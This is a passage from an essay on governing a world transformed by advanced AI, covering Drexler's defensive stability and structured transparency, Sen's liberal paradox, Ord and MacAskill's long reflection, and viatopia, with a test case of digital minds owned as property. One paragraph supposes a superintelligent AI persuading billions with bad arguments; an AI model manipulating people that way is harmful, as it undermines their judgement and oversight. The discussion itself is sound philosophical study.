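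*Coercive Cooperation* assigns rough payoffs to the choices facing two powers. If both seek mutual security, each receives 95. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the first receives 100 and the other −100. If both seek domination, each might win or lose 100, and neither can tell in advance which it will be. Drexler says informed, rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other.

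Cooperation depends heavily on each power's confidence in the other, because each would still gain 5 by betraying a partner that cooperated. If the contest for domination is worth zero on average, these numbers describe a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Root's model of the AI race. Inspections could remove the temptation. Suppose that Northland arms in secret, and that Southland, if it finds out, arms in time to make the contest even. Northland then expects 100 multiplied by its chance of escaping detection, so cheating would pay only if the chance of detection were below 5 percent. (Drexler gives neither the average of zero nor this calculation.) Southland would probably demand a much higher chance of detection than 5 percent before it disarmed, because it stands to lose everything if it misses the warning signs.

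Drexler's goal is defensive stability, a condition in which every state can defend itself and verify that no other is preparing to attack. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

Defence can succeed even if it costs more than attack. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler points out that comparisons between the two usually assume similar amounts of each, whereas states could agree to build far more defences than offensive weapons. Suppose that stopping one missile takes five interceptors and that an interceptor costs as much as a missile. Equal spending would favour the attacker. But if a treaty limited each side to 100 missiles and allowed it 1,000 interceptors, 500 interceptors could stop a full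 attack, leaving 500 in reserve. A contributor to the discussion of *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* paraphrases Drexler as saying that defensive build-ups have usually been hard to tell from offensive ones, and that better verification could help states tell them apart.

The treaty fails if Northland has hidden another thousand missiles, or if engineers can easily turn an interceptor into an offensive weapon. Drexler expects AI to help states design, mass-produce and inspect the necessary systems. He does not describe the systems in detail because, he argues, any realistic arrangement would be very complex. That may be true, but without the details it is hard to assess defensive stability, on which the rest of his proposal depends.

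Interceptors are no use against an engineered pandemic, but Drexler suggests that AI could watch gene synthesis everywhere and stop anyone from making a dangerous organism. More generally, he says that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything", and concedes that this immediately suggests dystopian possibilities.

### How rivals would reach an agreement

Drexler does not expect governments to accept any of this now. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* describes a scenario in which they keep competing while analysts on each side study defensive systems, draft agreements and talk informally to their counterparts. As AI advances, the outcome of a war becomes harder to predict. Fear of this uncertainty eventually breaks the old consensus, and leaders adopt the analysts' plans, which they had not requested.

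One power could also press the other to cooperate. Drexler borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which promises a punishment the speaker might not want to carry out, and a warning, which describes what would happen anyway. Northland could warn Southland that an unlimited race might destroy both countries, and offer terms that would benefit both.

The plan is most fragile when one country is about to win. On the figures above, a country that felt 95 percent sure of success would have reason to refuse an equal split. Drexler answers that no country could justify such confidence, since rivals may have secret weapons and nobody knows how a war between AI-equipped forces would go. He adds that a country that did become confident might provoke a pre-emptive attack. But leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to win, and an unjustified belief that they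 will win is enough to make them refuse a deal.

### Structured transparency

Verification can reveal too much. Southland needs to know that Northland is not planning an attack, but Southland inspectors who could see everything would also learn where to strike. Citizens have a similar problem with their own police, as the freedom tag showed.

Drexler's answer is structured transparency, a term he proposed to the computer scientists and governance researchers who developed the idea. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it by how well a system follows set standards about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. The idea is much older than the name. A secret ballot reveals the total without revealing anyone's vote, and a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a bag without showing the police what else is inside.

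In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler lists several tools that designers could combine:

- Query filtering limits which questions an investigator may ask. The system might answer whether a laboratory has ordered parts of a dangerous virus, but not which political meetings its staff attend.
- Redaction removes names and other identifying details, and officials can recover them only with further permission.
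- Rate control limits the number of questions, so that nobody can use the system to watch a whole population.
- Time windows close old records, or delay the release of information that would be useful to an attacker today.
- Multi-party permissions require several people or institutions to approve a sensitive step, perhaps by holding separate parts of an encryption key.

In a domestic system, AI might search a large amount of private data inside a secure boundary and report only signs of specific threats, such as a planned bombing. Human investigators could then ask a limited number of questions about that case. If they found substantial evidence, they could obtain wider access, much as they might obtain a subpoena today.

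Arms-control agreements have used simpler versions of the same tools. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile sites and left their silos open to satellite observation. In the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, the United States, Russia and other countries agreed to surveillance flights over each other's territory, with limits on the number of flights and the sensors aircraft could carry. These precedents show that hostile states will sometimes reveal selected secrets. But large missiles are much easier to count than AI models or biological experiments, so we can learn less from these precedents about the newer dangers.

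Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles to controlling information. Anyone who receives a copy of the information can use it for something else. Useful facts often come bundled with irrelevant ones, as when a driver's licence shown to prove someone's age also reveals their address. And an auditor who prevents abuse by others may need access that they could abuse themselves.

They think cryptography could reduce the last two problems. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate an answer together without showing one another their data. An inspector could use this to learn whether a forbidden activity had taken place, and nothing else. *Defense-favoured coordination* suggests that, even in the near term, secure AI systems could act as trusted go-betweens for groups that want to share sensitive information without wider disclosure.

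These methods would protect an unpopular thinker better than the freedom tag. Two people could talk privately about whether digital workers suffer, and no officer could listen out of curiosity. But the AI might still process the conversation, and whether it reported them would depend on the list of threats. If the law treated helping a digital worker escape as sabotage, the system could correctly report the first rescuers.

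Rate control has a similar limit. If the police could ask only 1,000 questions a year, they could not follow 50 million citizens, but they could still follow the 200 leading abolitionists. A filter could forbid such questions, but only if the people who wrote it wanted to protect abolitionists.

Trask and colleagues describe their tools as "morally agnostic", and ask for whom a supposedly ideal flow of information is ideal. Designers must also decide who may change the rules for that flow. If seven institutions hold keys and all must agree to a change, any one of them can stop the others from widening surveillance, but also from removing a bad definition of a threat. Drexler names complexity, reliability and trust as the main difficulties, but designers could overcome all three and still build a system that enforces a mistaken rule.

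### Whether the result is a singleton

Drexler wants many compatible policies instead of one pattern for the world, and he expects the great powers to keep their autonomy. RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people can realise the benefits of AI only if a global security architecture maintains enough stability among competing actors.

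Paretotopia has no ruler, but that does not settle whether it is a singleton. Bostrom allows that a singleton could form without a government if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. But two rich countries that prefer trade to war do not share all their values, and that preference alone does not give them joint power to set taxes, divide territory or put down a challenger.

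Their security system might provide some of that power. If the great powers jointly ran a network that could stop anyone from rearming, allowed no country to leave it, and agreed on how to divide the asteroids, the arrangement would come very close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. But if each country ran its own defences and could withdraw, the world would still have several powers at the top.

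Whether Drexler's agreement could correct its mistakes depends more on whether countries can withdraw than on whether it is called a singleton. A country that can leave can refuse to enforce a mistaken rule and show the others how it fares without it. Drexler could say that leaving would be harmless because everyone else's defences would still work, which is plausible for missiles but much less so for engineered diseases. One unmonitored laboratory might endanger the whole world, so other countries would be unlikely to allow one. Drexler's agreement would therefore have to become more like a singleton as cheap technology became more dangerous.

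Strong defences could also protect an abusive government. Yudkowsky worried that if defence were easier than attack, nobody could rescue the victims of a "hell polis". The same worry applies to a country behind Drexler's interceptors. Drexler said in the talk that one can describe situations in which oppression is mitigated in a stable way, but he did not describe them there. Foreign ideas, trade and the example of freer countries could still help the victims, but foreign armies could not intervene, which would also spare the victims a war.

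### Sen's liberal paradox

Even an agreement that everybody prefers may be illiberal. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for turning every possible set of individual preferences into a choice for society can always satisfy two modest requirements.

Under the Pareto principle, society should not choose an outcome if everyone prefers a different one. Minimal liberty gives at least two people the final say over at least one private matter each. Sen's examples include the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

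His best-known illustration involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

Three rankings follow:

- Prude has the final say over his own reading, so "nobody reads" must rank above "Prude reads".
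- Lewd has the final say over his, so "Lewd reads" must rank above "nobody reads".
- Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle puts it higher.

The rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome society chooses, another ranks above it. If society respects both men's liberty, Lewd reads the book, although both would have preferred Prude to read it.

Treaties can have the same problem. Suppose that Northland values its free press, Southland values its freedom to experiment with new kinds of minds, and each government dislikes the other's freedom more than it values its own. Both governments would then see a treaty banning both freedoms as an improvement. If most citizens agreed with their governments, so would almost everyone, and the journalists and experimenters would be among the few exceptions that "almost" allows.

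The conflict arises only when people care about each other's private choices. Sen thought the best guarantee of liberty might be for people to develop values that respect those choices, rather than to find a better voting rule. Another answer is to let people trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and neither would have lost a liberty against his will. This fits Drexler's approach well, because a richer world has more to trade. But someone would have to check that Prude read the book, and policing the bargain could intrude on private life far more than the reading did.

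Later work suggests the problem is hard to avoid. Mapping Ignorance describes a 2019 proof by Chung that rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when each person understands and describes the same events differently. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* extends Sen's paradox to the republican idea of freedom, under which people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person leaves them alone. It also argues that limiting which preferences count, a standard way out of the paradox, is harder to use for this kind of freedom.

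### Paying to end a wrong

Sen's example involves harmless reading, but in the test case, owners profit from digital workers whom the law treats as equipment. Freeing the workers would make the owners poorer, and under a strict Pareto standard, a single owner's loss would disqualify the reform.

Giving the workers legal standing would not solve this. Their gains would then count, but the standard has no way to weigh a million freed minds against one poorer owner. It also starts from what people have now, however they got it, so if the owners are already rich from unpaid labour, it protects that wealth as fully as any other.

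Drexler uses the standard to choose which futures to aim for, not to give every loser a veto, and his "almost" allows for some people to lose. But he wants a plan acceptable to the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor, which would give planners a reason to leave out reforms that threatened a powerful industry. His list of people to satisfy does not include digital minds, and as legal property they could not ask to be added.

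Drexler's description of AI as a resource could make AI systems' interests even easier to overlook, because people do not usually ask whether a resource has interests. But in a note to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says he takes the welfare of AI models seriously and thinks that treating them as humanlike by default makes it harder to think clearly about their welfare. He may be right that a machine's interests, if it has any, would differ greatly from ours, but someone would still have to look for them, and his plan does not assign that job to anyone.

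The best reply on Drexler's behalf is that abundance makes compensation cheap. If the economy grew a thousandfold, society could repay the owners for everything they had owned before the boom with at most 0.1 percent of the new total. Even if society freed the workers without paying, an owner who had half of her wealth in digital workers would end up 500 times richer than before, as long as the rest grew with the economy. On the logarithmic scale, she would gain 6.21 instead of 6.91.

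This could persuade owners who would otherwise fight abolition to the end. Britain set a partial precedent in the 1830s, when Parliament helped end slavery by agreeing to pay slave owners £20 million, but it gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. An abundant society could afford to compensate the digital workers as well, if it recognised that it owed them something.

The price depends on when the society acts. Before the boom, owners compare the reform with what they have today, so nearly any share of a thousandfold increase looks generous. After the boom, the owner in the example would see abolition as the loss of half her new fortune, and full compensation would cost a thousand times more. People could agree in advance to share the gains, as in the early bargains about the future that MacAskill discusses, but in the test case nobody finds the argument for digital minds until decades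 after the founding.

Human abundance may also depend on what digital workers are owed. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold because 8 trillion digital minds work alongside 8 billion humans. If society decides that all of them deserve equal shares, each human will receive about as much as the average person has today. Digital minds might need much less than humans, which would leave more for everyone else. But if they are owed equal shares, most of the wealth meant for compensation already belongs to them.

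Drexler admits that greater wealth does not remove the desire for power over others, and an owner who enjoys being obeyed may turn down any payment. Abolitionists would then have to argue that she should lose something she values, and that would not be a Pareto improvement because it would leave her worse off.

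## The long reflection of Ord and MacAskill

Asking an owner to give up something she values takes a moral argument, and societies have often needed generations to find and accept such arguments. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to reflect for as long as it needs before it does anything it cannot undo, a period they call the long reflection. If nobody may take certain steps for centuries, someone has to be able to stop the people who try, though neither philosopher presents the long reflection as a plan for a world government.

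### Safety, debate, action

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", a condition in which existential risk (the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards commits itself to a grand vision of its future, such as settling other galaxies.

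Ord hopes that the debate will end in a final answer about which future is best, but he allows that it may not. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post, quotes the main passages. He thinks that if moral questions have true answers, people should look for them. If there are none, people should aim for whatever they would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If reason cannot settle some disputes, people should seek the future that best reconciles the remaining views, perhaps by dividing the galaxies between them.

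Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue during the long reflection. Ord asks that humanity be confident enough in the broad shape of its goal, even if the debate is unfinished, before each step that could lock in much of the future, such as genetically redesigning human beings. He compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects spanned several centuries and many fields.

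MacAskill starts from how badly intelligent people have gone wrong before. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally committed but defended slavery as a precondition for some people to live well. Like Williams, MacAskill thinks people today are probably making equally bad mistakes, and he wants them to find out which before spreading them to the stars. He imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating what is valuable. If they never agreed, they might devote part of civilisation to art and other familiar goods and other parts to pure bliss.

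He also considers the quicker method of giving each of 10 billion people about a thousand galaxies and letting them trade. He expects that this would turn out pretty well, but he worries that, if moral questions have correct answers, many of the owners might never find them.

### How long it might take

The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists several estimates of how long the debate should last, including those of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy. Ord returned to the question in a 2026 reply to Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*.

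| Who and when | Suggested length |
|---|---|
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years or more |
| MacAskill, September 2018 | perhaps a million years |
| Global Priorities Institute, 2019 | perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Dai, 2019 | thousands or millions of years |
| Ord, 2020 | centuries or more |
| MacAskill, 2022 | many centuries |
| Ord, 2026 | ideally thousands of years |

Humanity would lose little by waiting, by cosmic standards. Galaxies are moving out of reach, but Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, 10,000 years of debate would reduce what humanity could ever reach by one part in 500,000, and a million years would reduce it by one part in 5,000.

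A disaster during the wait would be far worse. If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000 each year, for example, the total chance would be about 10 percent over 10,000 years, and humanity would almost certainly die out within a million years. A longer debate would therefore need more nearly perfect protection against extinction.

### Which institutions need a central power

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) adds institutions to the proposal. He wants moral ideas to spread because people find them convincing, and argues that a society's high fertility or rapid growth does not show that its values are better. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that he considers free speech crucial and wants "fairly free migration", so that people can leave unattractive societies for better ones. He also favours political experiments, including charter cities, which have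 their own laws within a country. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power.

Countries could do most of this without a world authority. Any government can protect speech, open its borders or let a city try different laws. A central power becomes necessary when a government refuses, and that power then needs something like UniGov's embassies and army.

MacAskill also wants to keep any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the others economically or militarily. He suggests that this might require international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, and compares them to antitrust law. The largest country would have the most to gain by ignoring such a limit and would be the hardest to punish. Enforcing it would take an agency stronger than any single country, or an alliance that reliably acted as one.

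Delaying the settlement of space needs similar strength. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Will MacAskill* (2022), MacAskill says that a solar system would be very hard to conquer once people had settled it. A country that defied the delay and escaped being stopped might therefore keep any solar system it settled.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes several problems with the population limit. American and European antitrust law forbids only certain unfair ways of getting or using a monopoly, not monopoly itself. By that standard, a country that grew because people wanted to move there would have done nothing wrong. The limit also conflicts with free migration. If the United States and its allies are already strong enough to worry about, they might have to close their borders as soon as the limit took effect, and migration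 would no longer show where people prefer to live. People might also rush into a country about to reach its limit. If the growth came from births, according to the essay, probably no one could enforce the limit without atrocities.

Even free migration can be a poor guide to which society is better. The essay imagines a slightly happier society that has no children and survives on immigrants from a society that has them. Counting migrants would make the childless society look superior, although it could not exist without the other.

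### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill thinks people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. If nobody restrained competition between cultures, he argues, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would win, and their values might then last indefinitely. Protecting free debate therefore requires some rules that are hard to change, such as a ban on conquest.

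Ord considers a similar principle, that humanity should lock in only the minimisation of lock-in, but he prefers something softer. Humanity could delay the most drastic choices or require a large supermajority for them, as many constitutions do for amendments. He applies this even to human extinction, so that nobody could cause it by accident but later generations could still choose it if they found overwhelming reasons.

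A rule that a supermajority can amend is easier to correct than one nobody may change. But if an amendment needs 80 percent support, 21 percent of the voters can keep a bad rule in place.

The philosopher Karl Popper described a related problem, the paradox of tolerance, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A society that tolerates everyone, including people who want to destroy tolerance, may lose its tolerance. Popper wanted to answer intolerant ideas with argument where possible, and reserved force for movements that reject argument and turn to violence. His tolerant society can judge each movement by its behaviour and ease its restrictions when the danger passes. MacAskill's population limit would apply even to a peaceful country, because of what that country might do later. Founders who locked in the limit would make that judgement for people not yet born.

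Future generations may not share the founders' love of open debate. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of the book, observes that openness and flexibility are disputed values that future generations may come to regret. It still considers keeping their options open the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. This seems right, since a later generation could close an open society more easily than it could reopen a closed one.

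### Whether safety can come first

The most awkward objection to the three stages concerns their order. According to a summary on the EA Forum, nearly eliminating existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds. The long reflection was supposed to examine those decisions. For instance, if safety required Bostrom's freedom tag, people would already be wearing surveillance cameras when their centuries of open debate began.

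Ord wants few early commitments. He guesses that humanity could become secure with the bare minimum of binding international constraints needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. In 2026 he compared achieving security before reflecting to putting out fires and building good fire defences before sitting down to think. He admitted that eliminating every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification, but he expects traps during the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

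Dai is less confident that people would notice. He thinks that humans, besides lacking time, are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad, compete for status while claiming to discuss morality, and are easy to manipulate. He expects existential security only once people have largely corrected these flaws, because until then they might drift into bad values or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence. Ord agrees about many of the flaws and treats correcting them as part of the reflection. He is optimistic because people have made moral progress over the last three thousand years, even though few of them had the freedom to think about such things.

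Three thousand years of progress happened among many independent societies, though, so that record is weaker evidence of how people would reason under one authority that prevented conquest and held back new technologies.

The writer Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, raises a different difficulty. If careful, modest and altruistic people control the future, humanity has already avoided most of the worst outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events pass a point of no return and such people never gain control. Planning how they should conduct a long reflection does little to help them gain it.

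It is also unclear whether superintelligence would exist during the long reflection. Ord says he imagined the reflection happening before anyone builds it, and thinks MacAskill did too. But in 2018 MacAskill described a society with "vast intelligence" compared with ours, and discussed what to do once obedient AIs were running the economy. The two versions need different enforcers. In Ord's, humans would have to stop every attempt to build a superintelligence, perhaps for thousands of years. In the other, very capable machines could help keep the peace, but people would have to decide what to build into them before the reflection began.

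### Whether a central power would speed up convergence

Hanson argues that a power strong enough to protect the reflection would itself endanger the variety of values. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid all others, or competition between many independent groups might gradually favour whichever values spread best. MacAskill wants institutions that can restrain this competition. Hanson replies that institutions with that much power could cause the takeover. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulation than under competition, and says MacAskill doesn't even consider the risk.

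This could happen without a tyrant. A world council that limited the size of countries would have to decide which countries were dangerous and which political experiments deserved protection. Governments that wanted favourable rulings would learn to share the council's opinions, and ambitious students would study whatever its recruiters admired. After a few generations, most of the variety the council was meant to protect might have disappeared.

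Hanson is guessing, however, and part of his essay counts against his guess. He doubts that immortality makes values stable, because cities, companies and nations can outlive their members while their values change a great deal. A world council's values might change in the same way. That would make permanent convergence less likely, although the council could easily replace one mistake with another.

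In the interview with Patel, MacAskill proposes a weaker alternative to a strong world government, in which treaties are very strict about a few global problems, such as climate change and new weapons of mass destruction, and leave everything else alone. Similarly, a liberal constitution binds a country in some ways but lets its people live very differently from one another. Patel objects that the centre of a federation tends to gain power over time, as in the United States and the European Union. MacAskill answers that this might not matter if the culture at the centre were liberal and welcomed moral change, but he grants that this isn't guaranteed.

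He also concedes that good arguments have only a weak influence on what people believe. The reflection is meant to give that influence time to work while the enforcer holds back stronger forces, such as conquest. The weaker the influence of good arguments, the longer the enforcer has to stay in power.

Hanson's earlier criticism, from 2021, was that many small, ordinary decisions can change a society so much within a few decades that reversing them would be impractical. Preventing such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war. People who grew up in such a static world might come to think of it as ideal. And if ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

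Ord calls this a straw man and says that neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could show that the risk was low, make a safer version or establish that the risk was unavoidable. This is a good answer to the charge that everything would have to stop, but it helps less against Hanson's 2022 argument, because even a ban on one technology needs someone who can enforce it everywhere. As with Bostrom's black balls, how much the enforcer had to watch would depend on how cheap the technology became.

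### Pluralism and conscience

MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, an age of rival philosophies that ended when one culture became entrenched. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) points out that this age is also known as the Warring States period. The schools flourished while no empire ruled China. Schliesser doesn't think variety requires war. Max Weber attributed variety to the division of labour, while Plato and Al-Farabi seem to have attributed it to free speech and the lack of a uniform education. But Schliesser thinks anyone who wants variety to last should study the institutions that prevent empire, and he finds MacAskill uninterested in them. In an earlier post, *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, he complains that the only political experiment MacAskill mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities.

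This is a little unfair, since the population limit and the narrow treaties are both meant to prevent empire. But MacAskill doesn't work out their design, which determines whether an enforcer prevents an empire or becomes one.

In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) discusses conscience, starting from Kukathas's concern about forcing people to act against it. MacAskill's main example of moral progress is the Quaker campaign against slavery, which Benjamin Lay inspired partly by appealing to conscience, but Schliesser thinks the word "conscience" never appears in MacAskill's book. He also distinguishes between preserving many values so that people can explore them and accepting that some people will never want to explore. Pluralism that accepts such people has to tolerate closed-minded communities too. Schliesser expects indignation and resistance if MacAskill's movement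 appears to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent.

The conclusion of the debate would affect even a strict religious village that had ignored it for 500 years, although defenders can say that nobody would have to join. Dividing the galaxies would satisfy people who want a share for their own way of life, but not a community that believes humans should leave the stars alone.

### Growth, ordinary politics or a verdict from an AI

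Goldstein and Salib ask what the reflection would involve in practice. It might block economic growth. They say that an economy growing at 3 percent a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years (1.03²⁰⁰ is about 369). Growth on that scale would transform society while people were still discussing what they wanted. To hold the economy to a single doubling over the same period, someone would have to keep growth to about 0.35 percent a year.

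Ord would let most growth continue, but growth would make his few bans harder to enforce. A project that costs 1 percent of the world's output today would cost less than 0.003 percent of the output of an economy 369 times larger, so many more groups could afford it. But growth would almost certainly slow down long before 10,000 years had passed, even if nobody forbade it, because at 3 percent a year output would multiply by about 10¹²⁸ in that time.

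*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that stopping growth would also make people worse at thinking. Engineering and trade reward people who understand how the world works, and train habits useful to philosophers. In a static economy, one person's gain is mostly another's loss, so people would have more reason to use moral arguments as weapons in a fight over resources. The essay's historical example is Japan, which to the author's knowledge produced no great advance during *sakoku*, its long period of isolation. One country that shut itself off is weak evidence about a world full of open debate. The author also admits that MacAskill may not intend to ban growth.

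The reflection may already be happening. Goldstein and Salib say that liberal societies have been debating and revising their values for centuries, and ask what supporters of the long reflection would add. In comments from 2026, Ord accepts much of this and describes the reflection as a continuation of the messy process by which philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved morality. He would be cautious about giving it a formal structure, which might increase the risk of getting stuck. He adds a delay on radical steps, which is the part that needs an enforcer.

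The remaining possibility is to have a superintelligent AI do the reflecting, which might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. If its conclusion differed greatly from what people believed, society could obey it anyway, which Goldstein and Salib consider illiberal. The AI could instead argue its case in public like anyone else, but they suspect it would struggle to persuade people and so might change little.

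MacAskill chose the second course in 2018. He said it would be reckless to tell AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He thought they should offer arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements or, at most, handed them over gradually. Goldstein and Salib may underestimate how persuasive such an AI could be. An AI that could persuade billions of people with good arguments could presumably also do it with bad ones, and if Dai is right about how easily people are manipulated, they might not be able to tell the good arguments from the bad.

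### Who decides that it is over

*Reading List Preview* asks who "we" are when Ord writes that we will reflect on what we truly desire. Most people alive during the Renaissance took no part in it and never voted for its results. The people who took part in a long reflection might likewise be those who enjoy reflecting, and after centuries of it they might have little sympathy for anyone who still disagreed. The post also doubts that people could ever know they had considered every serious view.

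Ord wants humanity to be sufficiently confident before each irreversible step, so the long reflection might never have a single end date. Somebody would still have to judge whether people were confident enough. Requiring unanimity would invite the endless veto that Hanson fears, but if a bare majority were enough, it could commit humanity for good out of a passing enthusiasm.

A high threshold helps, but a long reflection gives people many chances to make the wrong choice. Suppose that people vote every 50 years on whether to begin settling the galaxy, and that each vote has an independent 1 percent chance of approving a disastrous plan. Over 10,000 years, the chance that at least one of the 200 votes would approve such a plan is about 87 percent. Real votes would not be independent, and people might learn from each debate. Still, people could correct a mistaken rejection at the next vote,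 but they might never be able to undo a mistaken approval.

In practice, the enforcer would make the final decision about when launches begin, just as Goertzel's Nanny would about when its term ends. The enforcer could permit a launch early or ignore a vote to begin.

### Digital minds during the reflection

The "humans only" charter in the test case is the kind of error that the long reflection is meant to find. Philosophers, protected by free speech, would have centuries to develop the argument for digital minds before humanity could carry the mistake to other galaxies.

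The owners would go on wronging the workers during the debate. If they kept a billion workers running at a time and replaced each after a year, they would delete 300 billion over a debate of 300 years. The rule against irreversible steps wouldn't prevent this, because Ord wants to delay steps that settle humanity's future, and deleting a mind doesn't do that, though it is irreversible for that mind. He might count the creation of digital minds as a radical step and postpone it, but the founders in the test case already regard them as equipment.

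People may also be slower to notice the wrong in a world that considers itself safe. A commenter on the stagnation essay suggests that much moral dedication comes from desperation about the state of the world, and that a long reflection assumes somebody has already dealt with the urgent problems. Abolitionists would have to persuade a comfortable society that one of the worst problems had existed from the beginning.

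If MacAskill's limit on population counted only humans, a country at its limit could still run a trillion digital workers and become far stronger than its neighbours, which the limit was supposed to prevent. Counting digital minds would close this loophole, but a government could count them purely to measure a rival's strength, without giving them any rights.

The digital workers would have no say in when the reflection ended. If humans grew tired of the debate and divided the reachable universe among themselves, each owner might receive a thousand galaxies and the legal right to fill them with more workers.

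## MacAskill's viatopia and constitutions that expire

The long reflection would require people to accept, at the outset, restrictions that might last for centuries. MacAskill's more recent proposals would require much less. People could agree to a one-month pause or a one-year constitution, and decide when it expires whether they need another. Frequent expiry dates would give them many chances to find and remove their founders' mistakes. But rulers could also use repeated renewals of short terms to gradually build permanent power.

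### Aiming for a waystation

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill suggests that after superintelligence arrives, people should aim for viatopia, an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He compares it to a good education for a teenager who has no career in mind, and to high ground for travellers who are lost. The long reflection would be one form of viatopia, but there could be others.

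MacAskill rejects designing a perfect society and aiming straight for it, because past utopias look horrible to later generations and ours probably would too. He has more sympathy for "protopians", who fix the most urgent problems one by one. But he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, and people would need a way to choose between them. For example, they might have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to have more time to think.

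MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to describe a good waystation without knowing the destination. Rawls's primary goods are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" would help a society whatever future its members preferred. His examples are material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, gains from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

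A society could have all of these and still commit a grave wrong. In the test case, where the founding charter gives rights only to humans, unpaid digital workers would supply much of the abundance. The rest of MacAskill's list therefore matters more for correcting errors. He wants a society to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. He also wants it to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these structures.

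Stability conflicts with keeping options open. People who cannot easily overturn their method of debate have given up the option of a better one, which is the lock-in paradox again. If the method has a flaw, such as letting only humans take part, that flaw will be hard to fix.

In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a podcast interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill suggests locking in a process of deliberation that allows experiments, as the US Constitutional Convention did, and leaving the outcome open. But the convention also locked in a wrong by barring Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barring any amendment to that clause until then. Congress banned these imports as soon as the clause expired, but slavery lasted until 1865.

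MacAskill promised later essays on what viatopia might look like in practice. A list of Forethought's newsletter pieces up to about early April (Forethought, 2026) includes some on AI tools for collective reasoning, but none is titled as a sequel. In the interview, he still left open who should hold power and when people should make the major decisions.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that "we" cannot agree on anything significant, so expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. Another asked whether viatopia should go "all the way down", with society never giving a final answer about how to live. Society could then correct any mistake, but it could also later undo a correction, such as a decision that nobody may own a mind.

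### One month, then one year

*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill 2025) suggests how people might reach viatopia without first agreeing to a long pause. Suppose the country leading in AI pauses its most advanced development for a month, which it could plausibly do alone while keeping its lead. By the end of that month, its leaders might see that they need another, and later a few more. They would make each decision with new information and better AI advice than anyone has today.

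A constitution could work in the same way. Once somebody has built human-level AI that does what it should, the leading country would invite representatives of every other country to a convention. They would have one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, including rules about who owns resources in space and what rights AIs have. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for one year and negotiate again before it ran out. The process might take months if people trust AI advisers, or thousands of years if they do all the thinking themselves.

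In a research note for Forethought, MacAskill gives a more detailed version. The United States would promise to pause for a month once a panel of experts judged that AI progress had crossed a threshold. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, although the US would probably still make the final decisions. The delegates would draft treaties on new weapons, space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights, if any, of digital beings.

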